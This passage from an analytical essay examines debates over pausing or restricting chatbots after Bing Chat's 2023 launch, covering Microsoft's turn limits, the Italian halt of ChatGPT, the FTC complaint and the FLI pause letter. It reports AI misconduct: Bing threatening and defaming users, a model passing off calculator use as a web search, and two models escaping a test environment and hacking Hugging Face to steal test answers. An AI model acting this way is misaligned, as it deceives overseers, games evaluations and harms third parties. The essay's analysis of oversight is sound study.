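Microsoft had taken Tay offline within a day, but it kept Bing's chatbot running and restricted it instead. As GeekWire noted, Microsoft had presented the preview from the start as an unfinished product and a way to extend testing beyond its own staff. On that view, the preview was meant to uncover behavior like the strange replies in its first week.

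Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post of 15 February 2023, sets out most of the argument. Microsoft had given access to a "select set of people" in more than 169 countries, and 71% of their ratings of the AI's answers were a thumbs up. Problems arose in chat sessions of 15 or more questions, which Microsoft attributed partly to the sessions' length and partly to the model's tendency to copy the user's tone. Microsoft also said it could not improve such a product "solely in the lab".

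The 71% approval figure is weak support because it covers only the answers people chose to rate. Approval of an answer about a recipe also does not show how the chatbot behaves in an argument.

Kevin Scott told Roose that their conversation was "part of the learning process" and that he was glad it was happening in the open. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI both gave such feedback as one reason for sharing the technology with the public. Around the beginning of March, Yusuf Mehdi said that Microsoft did not regret the release. He told NPR (*Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, 2023) that the bad conversations were "literally a handful" among the million testers it had by then, and that Microsoft had expected to find a few things that didn't work.

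This argument can hold even if the launch was rushed. If the preview is the last stage of testing, launching early moves some of the testing from employees to volunteers, and whether that is acceptable depends on how many volunteers there are and how much the product can harm them. But the preview was also a sales campaign. Microsoft was advertising it heavily, had "multiple millions" of people on the waiting list and planned a broad release within weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. News that the chatbot was going onto smartphones came on 22 February, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*. A company that has already planned the next stage has less reason to treat the current one as a test that the product might fail.

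### OpenAI's version of the argument

OpenAI made a more general argument that releasing imperfect systems makes later ones safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, the company argued for deploying successively stronger systems, with "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It reasoned that mistakes with weak systems do comparatively little harm, and that people and governments get time to adjust before the strong ones arrive. OpenAI saw the alternative as building something very powerful in private and having only one chance to get it right.

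Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It also wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but Bing users had an early version of the model while that work was still going on.

Public use can reveal abilities that a developer didn't know its model had. Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found the AI company Anthropic, told a conference that OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that its model GPT-3 could build websites in JavaScript. "You have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some abilities, he said, as The Washington Post reported. But Amodei was also worried that a company might unknowingly build a model that is very good at cyberattacks, and releasing a model to a million people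 is a bad way to discover an ability like that.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the assumption behind this argument, which is that AI improves steadily. If it does, each system resembles the next and lessons from one carry over, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress comes in a sudden jump, those lessons may not carry over. OpenAI believes progress is steady, but concedes that the risks of some future model could outweigh its benefits, and that it might then limit access to trusted users.

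OpenAI now gives pausing a much larger role. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI employees were using for long tasks and that misbehaved in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that testing before release must go together with close monitoring and "the ability to pause or roll back when needed". No customer lost anything in this pause. Still, the company most associated with iterative deployment now treats pausing as part of the method, whereas in February 2023 people argued as if Microsoft had to choose between pausing and learning.

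### The conversation limits

The preview began with no limit on conversations, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Microsoft introduced the first limit ten days after launch, in its *The new Bing & Edge* update of 17 February. After five turns, each made up of a user's question and the chatbot's reply, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input.

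| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| Later | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft announced within days, in its *The new Bing and Edge* post, that it was starting to raise the limits. It also announced a test of settings for the chatbot's tone, from "Precise" to "Creative", and said that ordinary searches would soon stop counting towards the daily limit. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* reported that the daily limit then rose to 100.

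Several of the later increases were announced in brief Twitter posts. Mikhail Parakhin confirmed the rise to eight turns per session on 4 March, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023). Two days later the limit fell back to six by mistake. Parakhin apologised and mentioned a new daily total of 120, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) reported. Mehdi announced ten turns the next day and credited "steady progress with quality of experience", but Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) noted that he gave no specifics. Mehdi also announced the increase to 15, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat daily turn limits expand to 150* (2023).

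Microsoft raised Bing Chat's limit to 20 turns on 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) suggests that users noticed the change before Microsoft's Michael Schechter acknowledged it. Microsoft later announced the 30-turn limit in its release notes.

### Why shorter conversations helped

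Because the conversation so far is part of the model's input, one slightly odd reply makes another more likely. After 20 rounds, the transcript may consist mostly of a quarrel, while the hidden instructions are no longer than at the start. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's paper on the product's safeguards, calls this "conversational drift". Clearing the conversation removes the quarrel, and the next reply starts from the instructions again.

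The session limit helps only if the danger grows as a conversation goes on, or if the limit cuts off a hostile episode that would otherwise continue. Both are plausible for the second hour of Roose's conversation. If every turn instead had the same independent 0.1% chance of producing a hostile reply, the chance of at least one would be about 0.5% in a session of five turns and 4.9% in a session of 50. A user who had ten five-turn sessions in a day would also face a 4.9% chance, so splitting up the conversation would not reduce the risk.

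The limit did not repair the model. The Associated Press found that the chatbot became defensive after "just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes, and the argument about the year was also short, so such conversations could still happen within the new limit. NPR noticed that the chatbot began responding to many questions by declining to continue, so Microsoft seems to have added a second restriction for these conversations. In April, Microsoft was still evaluating other ways to deal with drift.

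By then users could have 20 turns, more than the 15 questions at which Microsoft had said the trouble began. Its engineers may have made the model more stable, as Mehdi implied, or the company may have decided to accept more risk of hostile replies. The rate of such replies before and after each change would have shown which explanation was right, but Microsoft's announcements of the new limits did not include it.

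### What the 1% figure measures

When it introduced the limit, Microsoft wrote that only about 1% of chat conversations had 50 or more messages. A day earlier, spokesman Frank Shaw had said that 90% had fewer than 15 messages, according to The Washington Post. Microsoft had said the trouble started at 15 questions, which makes about 30 messages if replies are counted. The share of conversations at risk was therefore somewhere between 1% and 10%, or about 10% if Microsoft was counting only users' messages.

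The share of conversations that ran long is also not the share of people who had them. If long conversations happened at random, far more than 1% of regular users would eventually have one. They probably came from a smaller group of people who had them repeatedly, which would mean that fewer people were exposed but each of them was exposed more. Some were journalists looking for a story. Others may have been the lonely or easily persuaded people Margaret Mitchell was worried about, and Microsoft had already noticed people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

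Small percentages also become large numbers in a popular product. In May, Microsoft opened the preview to everyone and reported more than half a billion chats in 90 days. If a "chat" meant a single turn, and a typical conversation had five, that was 100 million conversations, and 1% would be a million. Most long conversations presumably went well, so this is not an estimate of how many people the chatbot would have insulted without a limit.

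*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Microsoft's figure covers only the probability. A 1% chance of a rude reply is tolerable in a search engine, but the same chance of a reply that encourages a suicidal user to act would be a reason to switch the product off immediately.

### Could Microsoft have found the fault before launch?

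Microsoft said it could not find every fault in the lab, which is surely right. Scott went further, saying that such faults would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is doubtful, because when Microsoft wrote that long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", it was describing the tests it had chosen to run. Mehdi told NPR that the company hadn't expected anyone to have hours-long personal conversations with the chatbot, so it presumably had not tested for them.

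Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the release irresponsible, but he gave NPR a fairer defence of it than Microsoft's own. He said that a company that tries to anticipate every type of interaction may take so long that a competitor releases its product first, and that it is "very unclear" where to draw the line. This is true, but while competition explains why Microsoft stopped testing when it did, it gives users no reason to think the company had tested enough.

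The earlier complaint from India is harder for Microsoft to explain. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* cites a second user in the same forum thread, who said they had access from December to early January and quoted replies including "You are wrong, and I am right". This second report is a weaker warning than the first because it may have been posted after the February launch.

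Microsoft's best reply to the charge that it knew about the problem is that one complaint does not show a pattern. This is a good reply, because any large product attracts a stream of complaints, many of them mistaken, and it is easy to pick out the important one three months later. A single rude conversation, which began when the user told the chatbot that a rival was better, could have come from a fault that almost no other user would encounter.

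It doesn't answer the charge that Microsoft could have known. The company could have learned from the complaint what to look for, and a few employees could have spent an afternoon provoking the chatbot in the same way. Microsoft's own Responsible AI Standard, published eight months before the launch (Microsoft, 2022), required teams to have a way for the public to send feedback, a process for reproducing failures, and customer service staff who knew how to respond. The customer service reply in the Indian thread suggests that the staff didn't know how to respond.

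The Indian test partly supports iterative deployment, since a small release revealed the fault. But Microsoft then released the chatbot to a much larger audience and encountered the same fault again. Releasing in stages is safer only if somebody reads the reports from one stage before starting the next, and a rushed release leaves less time to read them.

Later research has shown that developers can find some faults before release, contrary to the claim that only use can reveal them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an existing model, deletes the last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI tried it on about 1.3 million conversations and compared its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour with what happened after release. The forecast rates were typically wrong by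 a factor of 1.5. The method would also have revealed, before release, the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in those releases, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. It can't measure faults that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

Microsoft did not have this method in 2022, but users were already quarrelling with a chatbot it ran, and it could have tested the new model on similar quarrels. However, the method works best with conversations from people already using a similar product, so it reduces but does not eliminate the need to learn from the public.

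### Harm, consent and the wish to have Sydney back

Narayanan objected most strongly to Microsoft's description of the fault. He told the Associated Press that it was "disingenuous" to suggest the failures were "just a matter of tone" when the chatbot sometimes defamed people, left users deeply disturbed and could suggest that they harm others. The chatbot had just compared the agency's own reporter, Matt O'Brien, to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. The accusation did little damage because the chatbot made it only to O'Brien, but it would clearly have been more than a problem of tone if an employer had come across it when looking up his name.

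This objection weakens Microsoft's account more than its decision to keep the chatbot running. Narayanan told The Washington Post that it was irresponsible to release the chatbot so quickly, and that it would be "far worse" to give it to everyone without fixing its problems. A company could address the second concern by keeping the preview small until it had repaired the model. Microsoft shortened the conversations but kept adding users.

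Gary Marcus complained in the same article that the companies were "using the public as subjects in an experiment" whose outcome they didn't know. Microsoft has a partial answer, because people joined a waiting list for what it called a preview, and it did not let child accounts sign up. Microsoft had also warned them that the chatbot would get some facts wrong, but accepting that risk doesn't mean they agreed to be threatened. The people whom the chatbot might defame in other users' conversations had agreed to nothing, so consent is a decent defence of rude replies to volunteers but a poor one of false accusations against anyone else.

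Other users complained that Microsoft had restricted the chatbot too much. A "Save Sydney" petition, now titled *#FreeSydney* (2023), gathered 1,661 supporters on Change.org, which also hosted the petition to unplug the chatbot. It affectionately calls Sydney a "child like weirdo" and says Microsoft has "gutted" it. The petition dates from 15 February, two days before the first limit, so either its author revised the text later or the complaint was about some earlier change. Despite its title, the petition called the change "understandable" and asked Microsoft to preserve a version of Sydney for internet history.

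There is better evidence that the limit was a nuisance. Within days, many users told Microsoft they wanted longer chats back, partly so they could search more effectively. Most of them had presumably never seen the chatbot make a threat. A shutdown would have taken the whole product away from them, which is the simplest reason to prefer restriction, if restriction works.

### When restriction is no longer enough

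People who defend restricting a system instead of pausing it have to say what would show that the restrictions had failed. Otherwise a company can respond to every new fault by adding another limit and promising to keep improving, and no evidence would count in favour of a pause. A rushed release makes this problem worse, because the managers who would have to order the pause are often the ones who hurried the launch.

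Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard required teams to document an acceptable error rate and plans for rolling the system back and turning features off, including how long each would take. If evidence showed that a system was not fit for an intended use, the team had to either stop promoting that use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. But the rule did not specify how bad the evidence had to be before a fix was no longer an acceptable response. In February 2023, OpenAI called for public standards across the industry on when to "pull a model from production use", though it did not propose one.

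Microsoft could have set a simple, usable standard for Bing by promising to take the chat function offline if hostile replies within the first five turns exceeded a stated rate, if the same fault came back after two attempted repairs, or if there was one credible report that a reply had contributed to someone's injury. The right numbers are debatable, but if Microsoft had published some on 17 February, people could have checked Mehdi's claim of "steady progress" against them three weeks later instead of taking it on trust.

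## The case for halting wide deployment until there are rules

If Microsoft had published a standard for taking its chatbot offline, the company would also have judged whether the chatbot met it. Some critics wanted governments to set the standard and apply it, and wanted companies to hold back new chatbots until governments could do so.

Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of Parliament and former cabinet minister, compared three options in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* (26 February 2023). Governments could leave the companies alone and hope they learned to release AI less chaotically. They could ban the technology outright, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had proposed when he urged AI companies to shut down their research. Or they could let research continue under rules and pause "large-scale AI deployment" until there was an effective framework for safety.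 In the article, such deployment included open-ended chatbots that quickly reach hundreds of millions of customers.

They rejected the first option because they had learned from social media that big technology companies often disregard consequences, and the ban because it might deprive humanity of advances in science and medicine. That left what they called the "Goldilocks choice". It looks obvious partly because they left out another option, in which a government writes rules while the products stay on sale and meanwhile makes companies report faults or pay for the harm they cause.

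Supporters of a halt cited drug trials as their main precedent. A company tests a new drug on a few people, then on more, and may sell it only when a regulator has seen enough evidence that it is safe. Supporters also pointed to the ethics boards that vet publicly funded research on people, and argued that chatbots able to manipulate their users need similar oversight. As an example of the harm that loose oversight can allow, they cited thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960.

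Bing's preview grew in stages, as a drug trial does, but nobody outside Microsoft could refuse the next stage. A drug regulator can refuse because evidence is missing, even if the drug has hurt nobody, so a company that cuts its testing short can't sell the drug. Under a system like that, haste would be reason enough to hold a product back. But the system works because regulators have already specified what a company must test, and because a drug treats a particular condition at a particular dose. A chatbot answers questions about anything, and Microsoft was changing Bing's every few days. In February 2023 there was no required trial for Microsoft to skip.

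Haste also mattered in a different way here than in the petition to unplug Bing. Marcus and Rempel Garner described Microsoft and Google as in a battle that pushed both to release poorly vetted technology, but their moratorium would have held back carefully tested chatbots as well as rushed ones. If every company has to wait, however, none loses customers by testing for longer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems, argued at the time that regulation would put companies on an equal footing, so that those willing to risk the public's well-being would not profit from it. This is probably the best argument for a moratorium over a pause of one product, since switching off Bing would have left Google in just as much of a hurry.

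### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

A moratorium doesn't necessarily need a new law. On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organisation in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-4 any further. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. It is unfair if it meets all three of these conditions:

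- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Much of CAIDP's evidence came from OpenAI's own report on the risks of GPT-4, which included bias, disinformation and help with weapons. OpenAI had also asked forecasters how the release might speed up the race between AI companies, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect. CAIDP argued that OpenAI knew all this and released GPT-4 anyway.

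That is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it does little to show that the release was legally unfair. None of the three conditions concerns how quickly a company launched its product. Also, the forecasters were asked about competition between developers, which is different from injury to the people using GPT-4. Haste could help explain an injury, but CAIDP would still have had to show that one occurred.

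CAIDP cited one standard under which a rushed release would itself be a breach. The Universal Guidelines for AI, which a group of experts and organisations endorsed in 2018, would allow deployment "only after an adequate evaluation" of a system's benefits and risks. They also oblige an institution to terminate a system if humans can no longer control it. CAIDP called these guidelines "established public policies", which seems too strong a label for a document that no legislature had passed. Even if they qualify, the statute, which CAIDP quotes in a footnote, lets the FTC consider such policies alongside other evidence but not make them the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

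CAIDP proposed more precise remedies than the essay did. It wanted the FTC to halt further commercial deployment of OpenAI's GPT models, require an independent assessment before any future deployment and throughout a model's life, set up a public incident reporting system, and start writing baseline standards for the whole market. It was less clear what would happen to people already paying for GPT-4, since "further" deployment could mean new customers or only new versions. CAIDP also described that month's open letter as a call to suspend deployment, although the letter asked laboratories to pause training.

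The FTC did open an investigation, Hamilton (2023) reported that July in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC over whether it violated consumer protection*. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) describes a formal demand for information about privacy, data security and possible harm to consumers, including to their reputations. The demand came three days after CAIDP supplemented its complaint, according to Logan (2023) in *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*. Three days is very little time to prepare such a demand, so the supplement probably didn't prompt it, though the original complaint may have. Several class actions against OpenAI had also begun in the previous month.

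CAIDP did not get the halt it wanted. OpenAI kept selling GPT-4 and released stronger models. In October 2024, another advocacy group, EPIC (2024), was still calling on the FTC to investigate OpenAI's products.

On the same day as CAIDP's complaint, BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, called on European and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and BEUC argued that consumers could not wait the years it would take for that law to apply. Its request was milder than CAIDP's, because the chatbots would stay in use unless an investigation found a reason to stop them.

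### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Also on 30 March, apparently acting independently, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the only halt of a major chatbot that spring. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

A software fault on 20 March had led the Garante to look into ChatGPT. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI confirmed that the fault could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts. The regulator's announcement of the halt, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, mentions this data breach near the top, and people often give it as the reason for the halt. But the order itself rests on four other findings,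 which Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, summarise:

- OpenAI did not tell people, whether or not they used ChatGPT, that it was collecting their personal data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms set a minimum of 13, and younger children could receive unsuitable answers.

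The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an emergency procedure, and the other members ratified it on 8 April. The order stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy until the investigation was complete. It did not formally ban ChatGPT, but OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder.

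On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and the two held a video conference two days later. On 11 April the regulator set nine conditions. It would suspend the halt once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The other two could follow later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists all nine, and the table below groups them by subject. The account of OpenAI's responses comes from the regulator's 2024 decision.

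| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A notice explaining how OpenAI uses personal data in training, which users can read before they register | 30 April | Published one and linked to it from the registration page |
| A way for users and non-users to object to the use of their data | 30 April | Provided online forms |
| A way to correct false information about oneself, or to have the data erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Offered erasure, and said it was still researching correction |
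| Consent or "legitimate interest", in place of a contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| An age gate that turns away minors on the basis of the age they give | 30 April | Turned away under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed |
| A plan for real age verification, working by 30 September | 31 May | Proposed several methods, then in September chose an outside company, Yoti |
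| An information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing them first, and the Garante objected |

Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline. The Garante seems to have been flexible about the details. It had said in its press release, *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy, 2023), that new users would have to declare they were over 18, but it accepted an age gate that let in teenagers who said they had a parent's permission.

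None of the conditions required OpenAI to change how the model behaved. The Garante had objected that ChatGPT made false statements about people, but it settled for giving those people a way to complain and have their data erased. That was realistic, since nobody knew how to stop a language model from making things up, and a demand for complete accuracy might have kept ChatGPT offline in Italy to this day. The halt could end after four weeks because most of what the regulator wanted was notices, forms and a question about the user's age, which a company can produce quickly.

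### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued after ChatGPT's return. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The regulator's December announcement, Garante Privacy (2024), said OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had trained ChatGPT on personal data without identifying a legal basis beforehand, had not been open enough with users and had no age checks. The full decision also penalised OpenAI for failing to run an earlier campaign properly in 2023. The fine was the first under the GDPR over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

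OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The judgment is public (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Garante Privacy has confirmed the result on its website and temporarily removed the annulled decision from the site.

The court annulled the decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, even over matters that affect people in other EU countries. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The court held that the Garante should have sent the whole case to Ireland, because a regulator can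 keep such a case only if it has already reached a final decision, and the Garante didn't reach one until November.

The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, and the judge never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations.

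The ruling also does not overturn the halt of March 2023. The court considered only the 2024 decision, and its reasoning would not obviously apply to an order issued almost a year before Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary. Repeating the Italian halt would be harder now, though, because a national regulator that wanted to stop ChatGPT would normally have to go through Ireland or show that the matter was urgent enough for the GDPR's exception for provisional measures.

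The halt changed OpenAI's conduct much more effectively than the fine did. The Garante imposed it ten days after the breach, and within a month OpenAI had added new notices, forms and an age gate. The fine took another year and a half, and then a court struck it down. But the halt was quick because the Garante acted before it had finished investigating, and Italian users lost the service based on findings that no court has tested.

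### Where haste came into the Italian case

The Garante did not mention competition with Google, a hurried launch or insufficient testing of the model in either its March 2023 order or its April conditions. It needed only violations of the GDPR to act, and a slower launch without a privacy notice would have broken the same rules.

But haste may well have caused some of the violations. The GDPR requires a company to assess privacy risks before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The first draft of the assessment that OpenAI later sent the Garante was dated 24 February 2023, 86 days after ChatGPT's public release. The Garante fined OpenAI partly for a similar omission, saying that the company had not identified a legal basis before it began training. OpenAI disputes this, and it also argued on appeal that the Garante had not properly explained why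 the GDPR applied to it from the day of the launch. OpenAI had called the launch a "research preview" and said that ChatGPT's popularity was unexpected.

If the Garante was right, haste can be sufficient grounds for a halt when it leads a company to skip a step the law requires before launch. A regulator can't do much about haste alone. Europe had such rules for personal data in 2023, but no comparable law required Microsoft to check whether a chatbot would threaten people. The Garante's order named only OpenAI and ChatGPT, so it did not cover the Bing chatbot whose behaviour had started the debate.

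### Whether regulators knew enough

Supporters of a moratorium agreed with the obvious objection to it, that no government was ready to run one. Marcus and Rempel Garner wrote that most governments lacked the "institutional nimbleness, or frankly knowledge" to keep up with AI, and Merve Hickok, CAIDP's research director, had told a congressional committee in March that government did not have the expertise. One reader of Marcus and Rempel Garner's essay went further, arguing that no existing agency could understand these systems, that people would never agree on ethical standards for them, and that nobody could enforce the standards anyway.

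The Italian case answers part of this. The Garante's staff did not need to understand how a language model works to see that a website had no privacy notice or that a ten-year-old could open an account. Italians also did not need to agree on a theory of ethics first, because the GDPR was already law. Enforcement was easy too, at least against a company that wanted to keep its European customers.

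That answer is less convincing for the faults that worried Bing's critics, which even Microsoft only partly understood. Supporters can reply that the company should have to produce the evidence, as a drug maker does, and independent experts should assess it. The regulator would then need to know less, though someone in government would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### When the halt would end

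Marcus and Rempel Garner wanted the pause to last until there was an effective framework, but elsewhere in their essay they wanted it to last until "we can be assured of the safety of new technologies". Both conditions are troublesome. A legislature could pass a framework within a few years, but no company could end the pause by improving its product. Assurance of safety might never come. Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects when the benefits are large enough, rather than waiting for such assurance.

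An open-ended halt also removes one of the reasons for being careful. If a company that tests for a year has to wait as long as one that tests for a week, the extra testing gains it nothing until there are rules. CAIDP's version is better in this respect, because a company could commission an independent assessment and pass it. But CAIDP did not say what score would pass.

The conditions of 11 April are a better model, because OpenAI knew what it had to do, by when, and that the halt would end once it had done it. A regulator could have set similar terms for Bing, with tests designed by an outside laboratory. Supporters of a moratorium could also have given it an expiry date, so that a government that had written no rules by then would have to justify an extension. Their essay includes neither terms like these nor an expiry date. This is a serious gap, but they could have fixed it without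 giving up their main idea.

### Getting round a national halt

Italy could block ChatGPT only for people who appeared to be in Italy. People there could keep using it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection seem to come from another country, or switch to a rival chatbot that the order did not mention. A moratorium in a single country would have the same weaknesses, and companies elsewhere would go on developing and releasing their products.

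How much it matters that users can get round a halt depends on the halt's purpose. A halt meant to keep a dangerous product away from people fails each time someone gets round it, as determined teenagers are likely to do. One meant to make a company change its product can still succeed, because the company loses most of its customers in that country and wants them back. The Garante's halt led to changes outside Italy in this way. OpenAI gave all European users a form for keeping their conversations out of its training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, and ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that some of the new information was available outside Europe too.

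This worked because the changes cost little and OpenAI had good reason to stay in Europe. Holding back a whole class of products for years would have cost the companies far more, and some might have preferred to leave a country that demanded it.

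## The case for pausing the training of stronger models instead

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The proposal would have left every existing chatbot on sale. FLI is a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March but became public on 28 March, earlier than FLI had planned. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, Gary Marcus and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

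FLI wanted every major developer to join a public pause that outsiders could verify. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not quickly agree to pause. During the pause, developers would write shared safety protocols with independent experts, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, lawmakers would set up AI regulators, keep track of large computing facilities and make companies liable for harm. Other research could continue, and FLI urged developers to make their existing models more accurate and easier to interpret.

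In its open letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) complained of "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy" AI, but it asked companies to stop only development. Three days later, its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirmed that the pause did not cover systems already on the market. The letter did not mention Bing's chatbot.

### Why FLI aimed at training

Calling for a pause on training was partly a practical choice, because FLI had to persuade only the few companies that could train a model beyond GPT-4, rather than the many that were building products on existing models.

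Large training runs are also fairly easy to measure. FLI suggested that a pause could apply above some threshold of computation, because most researchers consider the amount of computation a good guide to how powerful a model will be. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion values and 300 billion tokens, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. An inspector could roughly check a limit of this kind from the number of chips in a data centre and how long they ran. But OpenAI had not published $N$ or $D$ for GPT-4, so only insiders knew where FLI's line lay. Margaret Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

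FLI was also mainly worried about models that did not exist yet, "nonhuman minds" that might one day outsmart and replace people. A product pause comes after a developer has built the model, which is too late if the model can do damage while still in the laboratory. That risk was hypothetical in 2023, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no product pause could have stopped it. A more secure test environment might have, but the incident is still good evidence that FLI was right to focus on models before their release.

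### How haste enters the argument

FLI's reasoning, put as premises, goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems that rival people at general tasks can pose profound risks to society. (Danger)
2. Developers should build powerful systems only when they have good reason to be confident that the risks are manageable, and the more powerful the system, the better that reason must be. (Burden of proof)
3. Nobody, including the developers, can understand, predict or reliably control the latest models. (Ignorance)
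4. The laboratories are racing each other and are not doing the planning that such systems require. (Haste)
5. If they all stop for at least six months, they can use the time to agree on safety rules. (Remedy)

Therefore they should all stop now, and governments should make them if they refuse.

FLI expected developers to show that the next model would be safe before they trained it, and it took their haste as a reason to think they had not done so and would not. Its argument didn't depend on a fault in any product. FLI could have written the same letter if Bing's chatbot had always been polite, whereas the petition to unplug the chatbot depended on its threats. Haste matters more in FLI's argument than in the complaints about Bing because it counts against the whole process that produces the models.

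Haste alone isn't enough reason to pause training. Nobody would need to stop companies racing to build a better spell-checker, for example. FLI could have left haste out of its argument and still concluded that nobody should train stronger models yet, because a laboratory that spent ten years on a model it couldn't control would also fail FLI's test. The race mainly explains why the laboratories wouldn't stop voluntarily and why they would have to stop together.

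The remedy, a pause of at least six months, is the weakest premise of the case. FLI admitted in its FAQs that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and nobody knew how to show that a language model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If the protocols were not ready in September, the laboratories could either resume racing or stay paused indefinitely. The phrase "at least" allowed for both, and FLI did not say which it would want.

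In the same February statement that argued for iterative deployment, OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. FLI quoted this in its call for a pause and replied, "That point is now." This was a fair challenge, since OpenAI had accepted the principle without setting a date.

### Critics who doubted the danger

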